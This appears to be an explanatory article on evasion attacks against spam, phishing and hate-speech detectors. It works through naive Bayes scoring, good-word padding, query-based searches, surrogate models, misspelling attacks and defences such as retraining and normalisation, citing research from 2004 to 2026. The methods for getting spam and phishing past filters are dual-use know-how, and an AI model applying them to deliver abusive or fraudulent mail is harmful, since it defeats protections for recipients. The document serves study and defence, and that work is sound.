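# Evasion attacks on spam, phishing and hate-speech detectors

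## What a binary detector is and why it can be evaded

A *binary detector* is a program that sorts items such as emails, web pages or comments into two classes, harmful and harmless. Spam filters, phishing detectors and hate-speech classifiers are all binary detectors. Mail providers, browser makers and social networks depend on them because no staff could read everything that passes through their systems.

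People who write harmful items can keep rewriting an item until the detector labels it harmless. An *evasion attack* is a change to a harmful item that makes an already trained detector let it through. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004.

### From a message to a decision

Software often starts with *normalisation*, which converts the text to a standard form, for instance by putting every letter in lower case. It then converts the item into a list of numbers, its *features*. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes several ways to do this for the body of an email. One marks each word as present or absent, another compares how often a word occurs in the message with how often it occurs in ordinary language, and a third counts short sequences of characters. The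 same methods work on a comment. For web pages, *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) models detectors that code each property of a site as −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or +1 (legitimate). Many newer detectors use an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) represents each email as an embedding of 1,536 numbers.

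The detector then combines the features into a single number, the *score*, and flags the item if the score lies above a cut-off, the *threshold*. The naive Bayes filter, long the most popular kind of spam filter, shows the arithmetic plainly. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write its score as a sum of logarithms:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

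The first term reflects the share of incoming mail that is spam. Each later term is the weight of one word, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another.

In this invented example, the filter's threshold is 2 and half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero. The word "prize" occurs in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, so its weight is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.08. "Claim" occurs in 6% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, so its weight is 1.10. A message with both words scores 3.18, ignoring the small contributions of words it lacks, and the filter flags it. The sender then adds "agenda", which occurs in 0.5% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail and has a weight of −1.39. The score falls to 1.79, and the filter lets the message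 through even though it still offers a prize.

Other models replace the sum with a more complicated function. They typically still assign the label by comparing a continuous score with a cut-off, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) describe in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*.

### Two errors and one threshold

A *false positive* is a harmless item that the detector flags, and a *false negative* is a harmful item that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that are flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items that are missed. Moving the threshold lowers one rate but raises the other. A threshold of 1.5 would have caught the doctored message above, but it would also have flagged every legitimate message that scores between 1.5 and 2.

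That second group limits the defender. Suppose a mail service handles 500,000 legitimate messages a day. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it blocks 500 of them. If the operator lowers the threshold until the rate reaches 1%, it blocks 5,000, and some of those will be invoices, job offers and hospital appointments. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, expect a user whose filter blocks many legitimate messages to switch it off, after which it stops no spam. So the defender cannot answer each new evasion by lowering the threshold.

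Even keeping to a chosen false-alarm rate is hard. Hakim and colleagues set the thresholds of several trained phishing detectors to flag 1% of the legitimate mail in older public collections. On a 2025 collection, the same detectors flagged between 20.2% and 22.9% of the legitimate mail. A hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get roughly 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. The detectors were still good at ranking phishing above legitimate mail, but the thresholds didn't suit the new collection because one organisation's ordinary mail differs from another's. Hakim and colleagues also built a detector that scores mail only by simple rules and by its similarity to known phishing. It flagged 5.4% of the legitimate mail, still more than five times the target, and caught 86.4% of the phishing.

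Two widely used open-source filters, Rspamd and SpamAssassin, flag emails cautiously. In the tests reported in *PiMRef* (2025), they rarely raised a false alarm but missed most of the phishing emails.

Social networks face the same trade-off at a larger scale. According to Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2025, quoted by Social Media Today, Meta removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted to Facebook and Instagram, and removed less than 0.1% of all items by mistake. Since 0.1% of a hundred billion items is a hundred million, that limit still allows many mistakes. More than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one removal in ten could have been wrong. These figures include mistakes by human reviewers as well as by software. In the following quarter the number of false positives more than doubled, according to Meta's *Integrity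 Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that a company that removes more items at the same precision also makes more mistakes, so the rise need not mean that the detector got worse.

Some of the mistakes are easy to notice. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that in the autumn of 2026 Meta's platforms restricted the campaign of Brazil's President Lula, the American protest coalition No Kings and a candidate for the US Senate. Meta attributed the restrictions to errors in its systems.

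A filter that blocks 99% of a campaign of 1,000,000 messages still delivers 10,000. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. If the percentage holds for spam alone, up to about 10,000 spam emails a minute get through, or some 14 million a day. A block rate is also an average, so a later campaign can do better than an earlier one. If the 1% that passed share some property, a sender who finds out which messages passed can give that property to every message in the next campaign.

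### What counts as evasion

An evasion attack changes only the item and leaves the detector as it is, whereas *poisoning* corrupts the data the detector learns from. The attacker's change to the item is called the *perturbation*, whether it adds one word or rewrites the whole item.

Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of previously detected items that pass after the attacker changes them. It is easy to confuse with the detector's overall miss rate. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 phishing emails, and an attacker then gets 450 of those 900 through. The attack success rate is 50%, but the overall miss rate is 55%, because the detector misses those 450 emails plus the 100 it missed from the start.

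### Why detectors are exposed

Machine learning usually assumes that the data a model processes in use resemble its training data. Barreno and colleagues regard the failure of this assumption as the central security problem, because an attacker who controls some of the data can break it at will. Spam, for example, changes in response to filters because its senders choose every word.

The sender also needs only one kind of error from the detector, which is labeling a harmful item "harmless". In a task with a thousand classes, an attacker might want one particular wrong label, which is harder to get than just any wrong label. With two classes, a harmful item has only one possible wrong label, and it is the one the attacker wants. The "harmless" class is very broad. It includes newsletters, receipts, family letters and meeting minutes, and the attacker can imitate whichever is easiest.

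The attacker also doesn't need a fixed starting point. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, class spam as a "content-constrained" input, meaning the spammer may send anything that delivers the advertisement. A spammer who is willing to try several campaigns and keep whichever works has a much easier task than one who must get a particular message past the filter, a distinction that Barreno and colleagues draw.

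Attackers can easily try again after a failed attempt. Much of the theory of evasion is about how many attempts an attacker needs to find the best disguised item, meaning the one closest to the original. Huang and colleagues object that real attackers don't need the best one and can stop at the first that is good enough. But a filter may use hundreds of thousands of word features, and an attacker who had to test them one at a time would send a great many emails. Barreno and colleagues observe that sending so many may itself look anomalous.

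The attacker also benefits from acting second. The defender trains and deploys a detector, and the attacker then tries to evade it while it stays fixed. Gilmer and colleagues show why this order matters by reversing it. If the attacker had to commit to a method first, without regard to the detector, that method would produce a recognisable stream of items, and the defender could collect some and train on them. In practice the two sides take turns, because the defender can retrain. Lowd and Meek found frequent retraining effective in early tests, but the attacker has the advantage between updates.

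### What the attacker cannot give up

An attacker can change an item only so far, because it must still work on its human reader. Spam has to sell something, a phishing email has to get a click or a password, and an abusive comment has to hurt the person who reads it. If a spammer disguises every telltale word, the message may pass the filter but persuade nobody. Barreno and colleagues therefore expect a practical limit on how far obfuscation can go. The attack can still work if the reader notices the change, since people buy from badly spelled advertisements and are hurt by insults with odd punctuation.

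In *PhishSigma++*, Shang et al. (2026) distinguish what an attacker can change in a phishing email from what they cannot. The attacker controls the subject line, body text, displayed sender name, links and a few technical fields, and can easily pad or revise the text. The attacker cannot alter the routing records that mail servers add, or remove the link that carries the payload without giving up the attack. Shang et al. conclude that a detector should treat the attacker's prose separately from the evidence in headers, routing and links, which is harder to change.

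They also treat the results of sender authentication as beyond the attacker's control, which is only partly true. An attacker cannot make mail from a rented server pass as authenticated mail from a bank's own domain. But Hakim and colleagues realistically assume that the attacker can register a domain that resembles the bank's, or send from someone else's compromised domain, and pass the authentication checks for that domain.

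### What the attacker may know

How dangerous a weakness is depends on who could find it. Four kinds of knowledge matter, and an attacker may have any combination of them.

| Knowledge | What it covers | How an attacker may come by it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The type of algorithm, the learned weights, the threshold | Open-source code; a copy of the detector on the attacker's own machine |
| Features | Which properties of an item the detector measures | Publications and documentation; guesswork, since many detectors use similar features |
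| Training data | The items from which the detector learned, or similar ones | Public collections; the attacker's own spam and ordinary mail |
| Feedback | The detector's answers to items that the attacker submits | A test account; a public scoring service; error messages |

A *white-box* attacker knows the model fully. They can calculate how changing each feature affects the score, then make the changes that lower it most. A *black-box* attacker knows the detector only through its answers, or not at all. A *grey-box* attacker's knowledge falls between these. A plausible example is the attacker in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, who knows what kinds of website features detectors rely on and roughly which are easy to alter, but has no access to the model's parameters, training data or scores.

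Huang and colleagues advise defenders to assume a well-informed opponent. They borrow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They think the algorithm will probably become known and the features can often be guessed, while the training data are the easiest part to protect. They also warn that assuming an all-knowing attacker makes a test unduly pessimistic. A white-box result shows that a weakness exists, but a black-box attack with few attempts is much better evidence of whether a spammer could find it.

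Feedback deserves the most attention because it can make up for not knowing anything else about the detector. A *query* is a test item that an attacker submits to see the detector's answer. Some systems return the score and others only the decision. In the invented filter above, suppose the sender adds a word that lowers the score from 3.18 to 2.60. A sender who sees the scores learns that the word helps and can look for others like it. If the filter returns only the decision, the answer is "spam" both times and the sender learns almost nothing. Some attacks nevertheless work with decisions alone, by searching along the boundary where the answer changes. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need under 1,000 queries. That many queries is easy for a program calling an online service but harder for somebody sending real emails to a real inbox.

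An attack is *active* if it uses such feedback and *passive* if it does not. Lowd and Meek introduced the distinction for spam, where a passive attacker makes educated guesses about which words look legitimate and an active attacker sends test messages to find out. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) lists some of the channels that give a spammer feedback: non-delivery reports, error codes from the receiving server, and web bugs, which are tiny remote images that reveal when a message is opened. It calls the remedy trivial, since closing these channels defeats an active attack. That may be nearly right for a company's private mail server, but it is too optimistic for a public webmail service, where a spammer can open an account and check which test messages reach the inbox.

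An attacker with little or no feedback has another resource, which is to build an imitation. This *surrogate model* is the attacker's own detector, trained to behave like the target. In the version that Biggio and colleagues set out, the attacker knows the features and the type of algorithm but has neither the trained model nor its data. The attacker gathers similar data, say spam and legitimate mail from another source, and trains a surrogate on them. If the target answers queries, the attacker labels the data with those answers instead of the true classes, which brings the surrogate closer to the original. The attacker then has full knowledge of a model, though not of the right one, and solves a white-box problem on it:

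minimise ĝ(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

Here x₀ is the original item, x the changed one, ĝ the surrogate's score, and d a measure of how much has changed. The limit d_max is meant to keep the item working; for spam, it might be the number of words the sender can change before the message stops making sense. Biggio and colleagues have the attacker push the score as low as possible rather than just below the threshold, because a defender could lower the threshold slightly and catch an item that had barely passed. They also steer the search towards regions with many legitimate items, because the surrogate is more reliable there.

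The last step is to send the result to the real detector. An attack *transfers* when an item made to fool one model also fools another. According to NIST's survey of the evidence, transfer depends mainly on how vulnerable the target itself is and how complex the surrogate is. Transfer is never certain, so an attack that fools the surrogate still has to be tested on the target.

### Changing numbers and changing emails

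The minimisation above yields a list of numbers, but an attacker needs a real item, such as an email, page or comment. Researchers call the numbers that a detector computes the *feature space* and the real items the *problem space*. An attack in feature space edits the numbers directly, while an attack in problem space produces a real item.

A list of numbers often can't be converted back into a specific item. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019). Different items can share the same features. Barreno and colleagues give the example of "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words are present cannot distinguish the sales pitch from the warning. Other lists of numbers match no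 possible item, such as one that gives a page zero links in total but ten links to other sites.

Changes to a real item also have by-products, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. A phisher who wants one reassuring word in an email may have to write a sentence around it. That sentence adds other words, lengthens the message and changes the ratio of text to links, and any of these may raise the score again.

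Pierazzi and colleagues ask researchers to state four things about any attack in problem space. They studied malicious Android apps, but the list also applies to phishing emails. The first is which changes the attacker can make. Adding text is easy, but removing the link defeats the purpose. Second, the changed email must keep its function, so the link must still lead to the phishing site. Third, the email must look plausible to a person who inspects it. Fourth, the change must survive processing that doesn't involve machine learning, which for text is mainly normalisation. For example, converting the text to lower case removes a disguise made of stray capital letters.

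An experiment that edits only feature values may pass over all four, and so may report a success that no real email could reproduce.

### What surrounds the classifier

A deployed classifier is seldom the only defence. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) lists anti-spam filters, link reputation services, sandboxes (isolated machines that open a suspicious file or link to see what happens) and content analysis among the defences a phishing email must get past. Several independent checks like these, including the classifier, form a *layered defence*.

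Some layers concern the sender. Sender reputation is a record of how an address, domain or server has behaved before. Authentication uses three standards, which Hakim and colleagues summarise: SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, DKIM adds a signature to each message, and DMARC lets the domain's owner publish how to handle mail that fails these checks. Blocklists hold addresses and links already known to be bad. Rewording the body of an email changes none of these, so a message that evades the text classifier may still not arrive.

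Attackers can evade each layer in a different way. Besides registering lookalike domains, an attacker can put the harmful page on a reputable file-sharing service or behind a link shortener, which keeps it off the blocklists. *PiMRef* attributes the misses of Rspamd and SpamAssassin to rules about transport and formatting, which an attacker can satisfy by sending well-formed, properly signed mail.

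Human review is the most flexible layer and the most expensive. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, classifiers on social networks determine what stays up, what comes down and what goes to a person. In effect, the detector has two thresholds, and people review the doubtful cases between them. Hakim and colleagues build their email detector this way and allow the lower threshold eight times the false positive budget of the upper one. For the hospital with 10,000 legitimate emails a day and a budget of 1%, up to 800 legitimate emails a day would score above the lower threshold. At that limit, 100 would be flagged outright and 700 would wait for human review.

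## Changing the words of spam to pass a statistical filter

The earliest evasion attacks targeted only the text classifier, and most of them just added words. They exploited how a naive Bayes filter combines evidence.

### Why added words lower the score

A naive Bayes filter compares the probability that a message is spam, given its words, with the probability that it is legitimate. Bayes' rule expresses both through quantities that relate to the training mail. In the ratio of the two, the overall probability of the words cancels out:

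P(spam | words) / P(legitimate | words) = [P(spam) × P(words | spam)] / [P(legitimate) × P(words | legitimate)]

No training collection contains every combination of words, so the filter can't estimate P(words | spam) directly by counting messages. The "naive" assumption that words occur independently within each class lets the filter use a product instead, P(word 1 | spam) × P(word 2 | spam) × …, and do the same for legitimate mail. Taking the logarithm turns the products into sums, which gives the score described earlier, a constant plus one weight per word.

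Suppose the constant is zero, the threshold is 1.0, and a spam message contains two words in the filter's vocabulary, with weights of 1.0 and 1.5. The message scores 2.5, so the filter blocks it. The spammer adds a word with a weight of −1.0, meaning it is about 2.7 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. The score falls to 1.5, which is still above the threshold. A second such word lowers it to 0.5, and the filter delivers the message with its sales pitch unchanged.

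Because the filter treats words as independent, a word also has the same weight in every message, whatever the surrounding words. The hard part for a spammer is therefore finding good words, so one who has found two can use them throughout a campaign.

### The first experiments

Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian filtering, argued in December 2002 that spammers could not find the words that make a filter treat an email as legitimate. He reasoned that the strongest of these are the names of the recipient's friends and terms from the recipient's work. These words vary from person to person, and a spammer cannot know them.

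John Graham-Cumming, of the POPFile spam filter project, tested two attacks on a Bayesian spam filter. He presented the results at a conference at MIT in 2004 and later summarised them in Virus Bulletin. In the passive attack, he added random words to a short spam message, and the filter delivered 0.04% of the altered copies. In the active attack, each altered copy also carried a web bug that reported whether it had arrived. He trained a second Bayesian filter on these reports to learn which words were associated with delivery. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message through.

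Graham-Cumming considered the attack impractical because it would take 10,000 messages to reach one person. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu pointed out that the attack is more worthwhile when a large group shares one filter, since the same words then get spam into every mailbox.

They also tested whether common English words would fool a filter better than random dictionary words. They took one short spam message, added between 10 and 400 words of either kind, and made 1,000 versions at each length. They ran these through two open-source filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes. CRM114 caught every version, and common words tended to raise the spam score it gave. SpamBayes can also label a message "unsure". With 100 common words added, it labelled 943 of the 1,000 versions legitimate and the other 57 unsure. Dictionary words were much less effective, and even with 400 of them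 added, it labelled only 858 versions legitimate.

When 50 common words were added, SpamBayes labelled 984 versions of the spam "unsure" and none legitimate, so Virus Bulletin is too generous in saying that the attack got past the filter with 50 words. Whether "unsure" counts as a success depends on where a user's mail program puts such messages. Critics raised the more basic objection that the test emails had very little header information. Most Bayesian filters use headers heavily, and a spammer's added words would have to outweigh that evidence as well. The experiment also used only one spam message, so it shows that common words can work against some filters but gives little evidence of how often.

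### A game against a fully informed spammer

Unlike these tests, which assumed a poorly informed spammer, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) assumes an attacker who knows every weight in a naive Bayes filter. It models filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter. The spammer earns 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses one point for each word added, so adding more than 20 words to a message always leaves the spammer with a net loss. The filter loses far more by blocking a legitimate message than by missing a spam message.

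The spammer's best move is to find the set of changes that brings the score below the threshold with the least effort. In general this is as hard as the knapsack problem, which asks how to pack the most value into limited space, though rounding the weights makes it manageable. If the spammer can only add words, and each takes equal effort, the solution is simply to add the words that most strongly indicate a legitimate message, strongest first, until the message passes.

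Dalvi and colleagues tested their attacks on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to it. With no attack, the filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words, it missed all 481. When the spammer instead replaced words with synonyms, which preserves the message's meaning without adding extra words, it missed 408. A linguistics list has an unusual vocabulary, which probably gave the attacker words that the filter associated more strongly with legitimate mail than those in ordinary mail.

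The new filter predicts how an optimal spammer would disguise spam. For each incoming message, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that such a spammer would have turned into exactly this one. It therefore treats a message as disguised spam if it lies just below the threshold and contains the most useful good words. This reduced missed spam from 481 messages to 93. False positives also fell, from two to none, because the new filter was designed on the assumption that a clever spammer would not send anything that looked like undisguised spam.

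The recovery depends on the filter moving last, because Dalvi and colleagues' spammer plays perfectly against the original filter but does not know that it has changed. When they let both sides continue for many rounds, the game never settled. Spammers used the best good words until the filter learned to associate them with spam, then dropped them. Once the words had disappeared from spam, the filter treated them as legitimate again, and spammers went back to using them.

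### Guessing good words

Real spammers fall between Graham-Cumming's random guesser and this all-knowing player. Lowd and Meek measured how well a spammer could evade filters using only public information, and how much test messages would help. They trained their filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May. The filters used almost 290,000 features, including words and properties of the headers, so the objection to Wittel and Wu's test does not apply here.

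One filter was naive Bayes, and the other was a *maximum entropy* filter, better known today as logistic regression. Both add up word weights and compare the sum with a threshold. Naive Bayes derives each word's weight from how often the word occurs in each class, while maximum entropy adjusts all the weights together to separate the two classes as well as possible.

Lowd and Meek set the thresholds of both filters to give a false positive rate of 10%. That rate would be intolerable in a real mail service, but some of the "errors" were messages that users had mislabelled. At this setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes. The high rate does not exaggerate the attack, because the filters were easier to evade in a brief trial at 5%. This was to be expected, since a lower false positive rate requires a higher threshold, which blocked spam exceeds by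 a smaller margin.

To compare the filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding a list of words whose weights total −1 to each message then gets half of the blocked spam through. They tried three passive ways of compiling such a list.

Adding random dictionary words raised a message's spam score. The typical dictionary word had a slightly positive weight, and adding 132 of them would have put the median spam message twice as far from the naive Bayes threshold as before. By 2004 most email was spam, and many spammers were already padding their messages with random words, so an uncommon word was more likely to indicate spam than legitimate email. This may also explain why random words did help against Wittel and Wu's SpamBayes, which was trained on a different collection of mail.

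Common English words did better, but a spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the words. Spam also contains these words, so they are weak evidence that a message is spam or legitimate.

The third method worked. Lowd and Meek ranked words by how much more often they occur in ordinary English than in a public archive of spam. Naive Bayes computes its weights in a similar way, but from private mail instead of public text. With the best lists, the attack needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy, and no queries to the filter. The ordinary English came from old sources, Reuters news of 1987 for the 112 words and internet discussion groups of 1992 for the 149.

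Those two numbers are best cases, however. The Reuters list that did so well against naive Bayes needed 735 words against maximum entropy, and the discussion-group list needed 257 against naive Bayes. A spammer without feedback would not know which list to choose. Paul Graham's argument also still partly holds, because Lowd and Meek's filters were shared by all users. A filter trained on one person's mail would give good scores to words that a spammer could not learn from a newspaper archive.

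### Searching for good words

A spammer with an account behind the filter can test words instead of guessing. Graham-Cumming's method wasted most of its messages because a message that scores far above the spam threshold stays blocked no matter which single word is added. Lowd and Meek solved this by first finding a message close to the threshold. They start with one legitimate message and one spam message, and change the legitimate one a word at a time to make it more like the spam, until the filter classifies it as spam. The last two versions differ by one word and lie on either side of the threshold.

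The attacker adds a dictionary word to a version of the spam that the filter just barely blocks. If the filter then delivers the message, the word is good. The simpler attack ends when the attacker has enough good words. In a more thorough attack, the attacker looks for the strongest good words by adding a word typical of spam along with each one. If the message still passes, the good word outweighs the spam word.

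| Attack | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words needed | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, best word list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Active, first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Active, best good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

*Words needed to get half of the blocked spam past each filter, from Lowd and Meek.*

The thorough search brings little benefit for its extra effort. Against maximum entropy, it takes almost 65,000 more test messages to shorten the list from 20 words to nine. Lowd and Meek reckon that 100,000 test messages are reasonable for a spammer with 10 million emails to deliver, while even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. All of these attacks work with yes-or-no answers from the filter. If a filter also leaks its scores, as Proofpoint's did in 2019, an attacker can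 use them to copy it.

The table also shows that naive Bayes was easier to beat by guessing, but the more accurate maximum entropy filter was much easier to beat by searching. The average good word had about the same weight in both filters, but maximum entropy put far more weight on a few features. Its strongest legitimate feature gave the median spam message 63% of what it needed to pass, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. An active spammer can search for those few features, which a passive spammer is unlikely to guess.

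To check this explanation, Lowd and Meek trained another maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words, though the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. An even stronger penalty would have helped further but made the filter less accurate on ordinary mail. The filter was therefore vulnerable because its accuracy depended heavily on a small number of words, not because of high accuracy itself.

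### What retraining restored

Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found only one that worked. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but the spammer can search the web for paragraphs rich in the right words or, as they suggested in 2005, have a language model write sentences containing them. A filter could also give deliberately unreliable answers, but the attacker would repeat each test and take the average, while ordinary users would suffer the extra errors.

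Retraining was the defence that worked. To test it, Lowd and Meek first added good words to actual spam messages, one at a time, until each message passed the filter or had gained 100 words. Of the spam that naive Bayes had been blocking, 63% got through with the simpler word list and 87% with the better one. With either list, more than 99% of the spam that maximum entropy had been blocking got through. They then added 5,000 messages to the training data, disguising the spam among them in the same way, and included these messages several times to give them extra weight. Both filters returned to within about 1.5% of their original performance, and in most cases blocked slightly more spam than before.

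In this test, though, the spammer used the old word list on the retrained filter and could not search for a new one. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. A list takes a few thousand queries to find, so a spammer with many accounts might find one quickly. The back-and-forth in Dalvi and colleagues' game also suggests that a word may become useful again once spammers have stopped using it for a while.

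Retraining a filter on spam padded with ordinary words may also teach it to treat those words as signs of spam. Virus Bulletin describes a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam that a filter was trained and tested on. The share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. They proposed ignoring common words or treating them as neutral, which would also stop spammers from using those words to evade the filter.

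### How many queries an attacker needs in theory

The word searches produce lists that work on most spam. A spammer may instead want to disguise one particular message with as few changes as possible. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned this into a formal problem, *adversarial classifier reverse engineering* (ACRE). The attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, may submit any others as queries, and learns only the decision. The task is to

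minimise a(x), subject to the filter labelling x legitimate, where a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

Here x* is the message the spammer would most like to send, x is the altered version, and aᵢ is the penalty for changing feature i. Removing the product's name would carry a larger penalty than removing most other words. The surrogate attack described earlier lowers the score as far as possible within a limit on the change, whereas ACRE makes the smallest change that gets the message past the filter.

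A type of filter is *ACRE learnable* if the attacker can always find the lowest-cost disguise with a polynomial number of queries. This means that the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages. Trying every combination of words would take exponentially many queries, which is impractical for a large vocabulary. If a polynomial number of queries guarantees only a disguise whose cost is at most k times the minimum, the filter is *ACRE k-learnable*.

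Lowd and Meek proved two results about linear filters, the kind that add up weights and compare the sum with a threshold.

If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like. The lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, because changing any other feature would shift the filter's score less for the same cost. To find that feature, the attacker measures each feature's weight by moving its value in ever larger steps until the filter's decision flips, then repeatedly halving the interval that contains the flip. Each halving doubles the precision, so the number of queries per feature grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

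Words are harder to exploit than features that can be adjusted by degree, because a word is either present or absent. Deciding whether a given word can change the filter's decision is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known for all cases. But the attacker does not need to know every weight. If all changes count equally, a simple procedure finds a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from the legitimate message and undoes every difference from the desired spam that it can undo without being blocked. It then looks for pairs of changes that a single other change could replace, and stops when no replacement works. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most helpful change would help more than the two least helpful changes in the current message combined, so a replacement would still be available and the procedure would not have stopped.

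On the Hotmail filters, the procedure did better than its guarantee. More than half of the disguises needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median disguise needed 23 changes to pass the naive Bayes filter and 10 to pass the maximum entropy filter.

Although the number of queries has a polynomial bound, disguising one message still took a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. When the attacker used only the 1,000 most common words in the training mail, these figures fell to about 25,000 and 10,000, and the disguises needed only 11 and two more changes. A list of 1,000 words picked at random from the filter's features worked just as well, so the reduction came from the length of the list and not from knowing which words are common. In 16% of the runs against naive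 Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy, the attack could not begin because changing words in the body did not flip the filter's decision. In those cases, the decision probably depended on features outside the body, such as the headers.

The proofs also depend on the filter being linear. Lowd and Meek give the counterexample of a filter that accepts exactly two messages. An attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying every possible message.

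### Neural filters in 2025

In a neural network, unlike a linear filter, a word's effect depends on the words around it. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, tested whether this makes word attacks harder. They used public email collections to train six neural filters, including an LSTM, which reads words in sequence, and DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model. On a collection built around the mail of the energy company Enron, each of the six classified between 97% and 99% of the test emails correctly.

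A later version of the good word attack, which adds a legitimate-looking sentence to each spam message, had little effect. Five of the six filters still had an accuracy between 91% and 98%. About half of the test emails were legitimate and left unchanged, so accuracy on spam alone fell roughly twice as much as overall accuracy, but this is still far from the collapse of 2004. The published table gives 59% for the sixth filter, a convolutional network. Hotoğlu and colleagues nevertheless describe all six as highly resilient to this attack, so two rows of the table may have been swapped.

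Attacking the words that made a message look like spam was much more effective. Hotoğlu and colleagues submitted words to the LSTM one at a time and recorded the score of each. In effect, this gave them a table of word weights, which an LSTM does not have. They used the table against all six filters, and the attack transferred unevenly. When they replaced the selected words with a marker for "unknown word", the LSTM and DistilBERT fell to 55% accuracy and the other four to between 76% and 89%. The lost accuracy came from spam, so the filters at 55% missed most of it.

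It is less clear that a spammer could profit, because a sales pitch without its key words may no longer sell anything. Replacing words with synonyms, the change that best preserves the meaning, left every filter at 94% or higher. Synonyms got most of the spam through in Dalvi and colleagues' game, but the attacker in that game knew all the weights and picked the best synonym each time. Hotoğlu and colleagues also note that many of the words they selected had no synonym.

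Misspelling a word can disguise it from a filter while often leaving it readable to a person. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) gave an attacker full access to several phishing filters and let it change letters inside words. With an average of 76 queries per email, one attack got 97% of previously detected emails past a logistic regression filter, the modern form of Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter. A stricter version that allowed only one typing error per word, in a limited number of words, succeeded 8% of the time and needed over 1,400 queries.

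The stronger attack succeeded only 21% of the time against a nearest-neighbour filter, which compares an email with similar ones from the training data. That filter was also less accurate before the attack. But against the most accurate filter, a small neural network, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, less often than against logistic regression. The old finding that the better filter is easier to attack therefore applied to two particular filters and is not a general rule.

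Kulal and colleagues defended the filters by normalising the text. They retrained the filters on text that had passed through a spelling corrector and a program that splits run-together words, and cleaned incoming emails the same way. The logistic regression filter then caught 94% of the emails that had got past it, compared with 16% without the extra cleaning. One of the five filters, a support vector machine, did slightly worse with the extra cleaning.

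The attacker, however, searched for misspellings that fooled the classifier alone, without knowing that a spelling corrector would be added. As with retraining in 2005, the attacker had no chance to adapt to the defence. The published precision and recall also imply that the corrector raised the small neural network's false positive rate on later emails from about 3.6% to 5.5%, so more legitimate mail was marked as spam. A spelling corrector also can't help against spam that contains no misspellings.

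### Emails that a language model writes

Language models can write such emails, and they can wrap a message in fluent, ordinary prose, as Lowd and Meek imagined. Hotoğlu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails, then tested the six filters trained on the Enron collection on them. DistilBERT classified 71% correctly. The other five classified between 32% and 46% correctly, which is worse than chance.

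A result below chance suggests a cause other than good disguise. The filters also misclassified many of the legitimate emails, and the legitimate examples they were trained on came largely from one company's mail from around 2000. They might have had trouble classifying any modern email, whoever wrote it.

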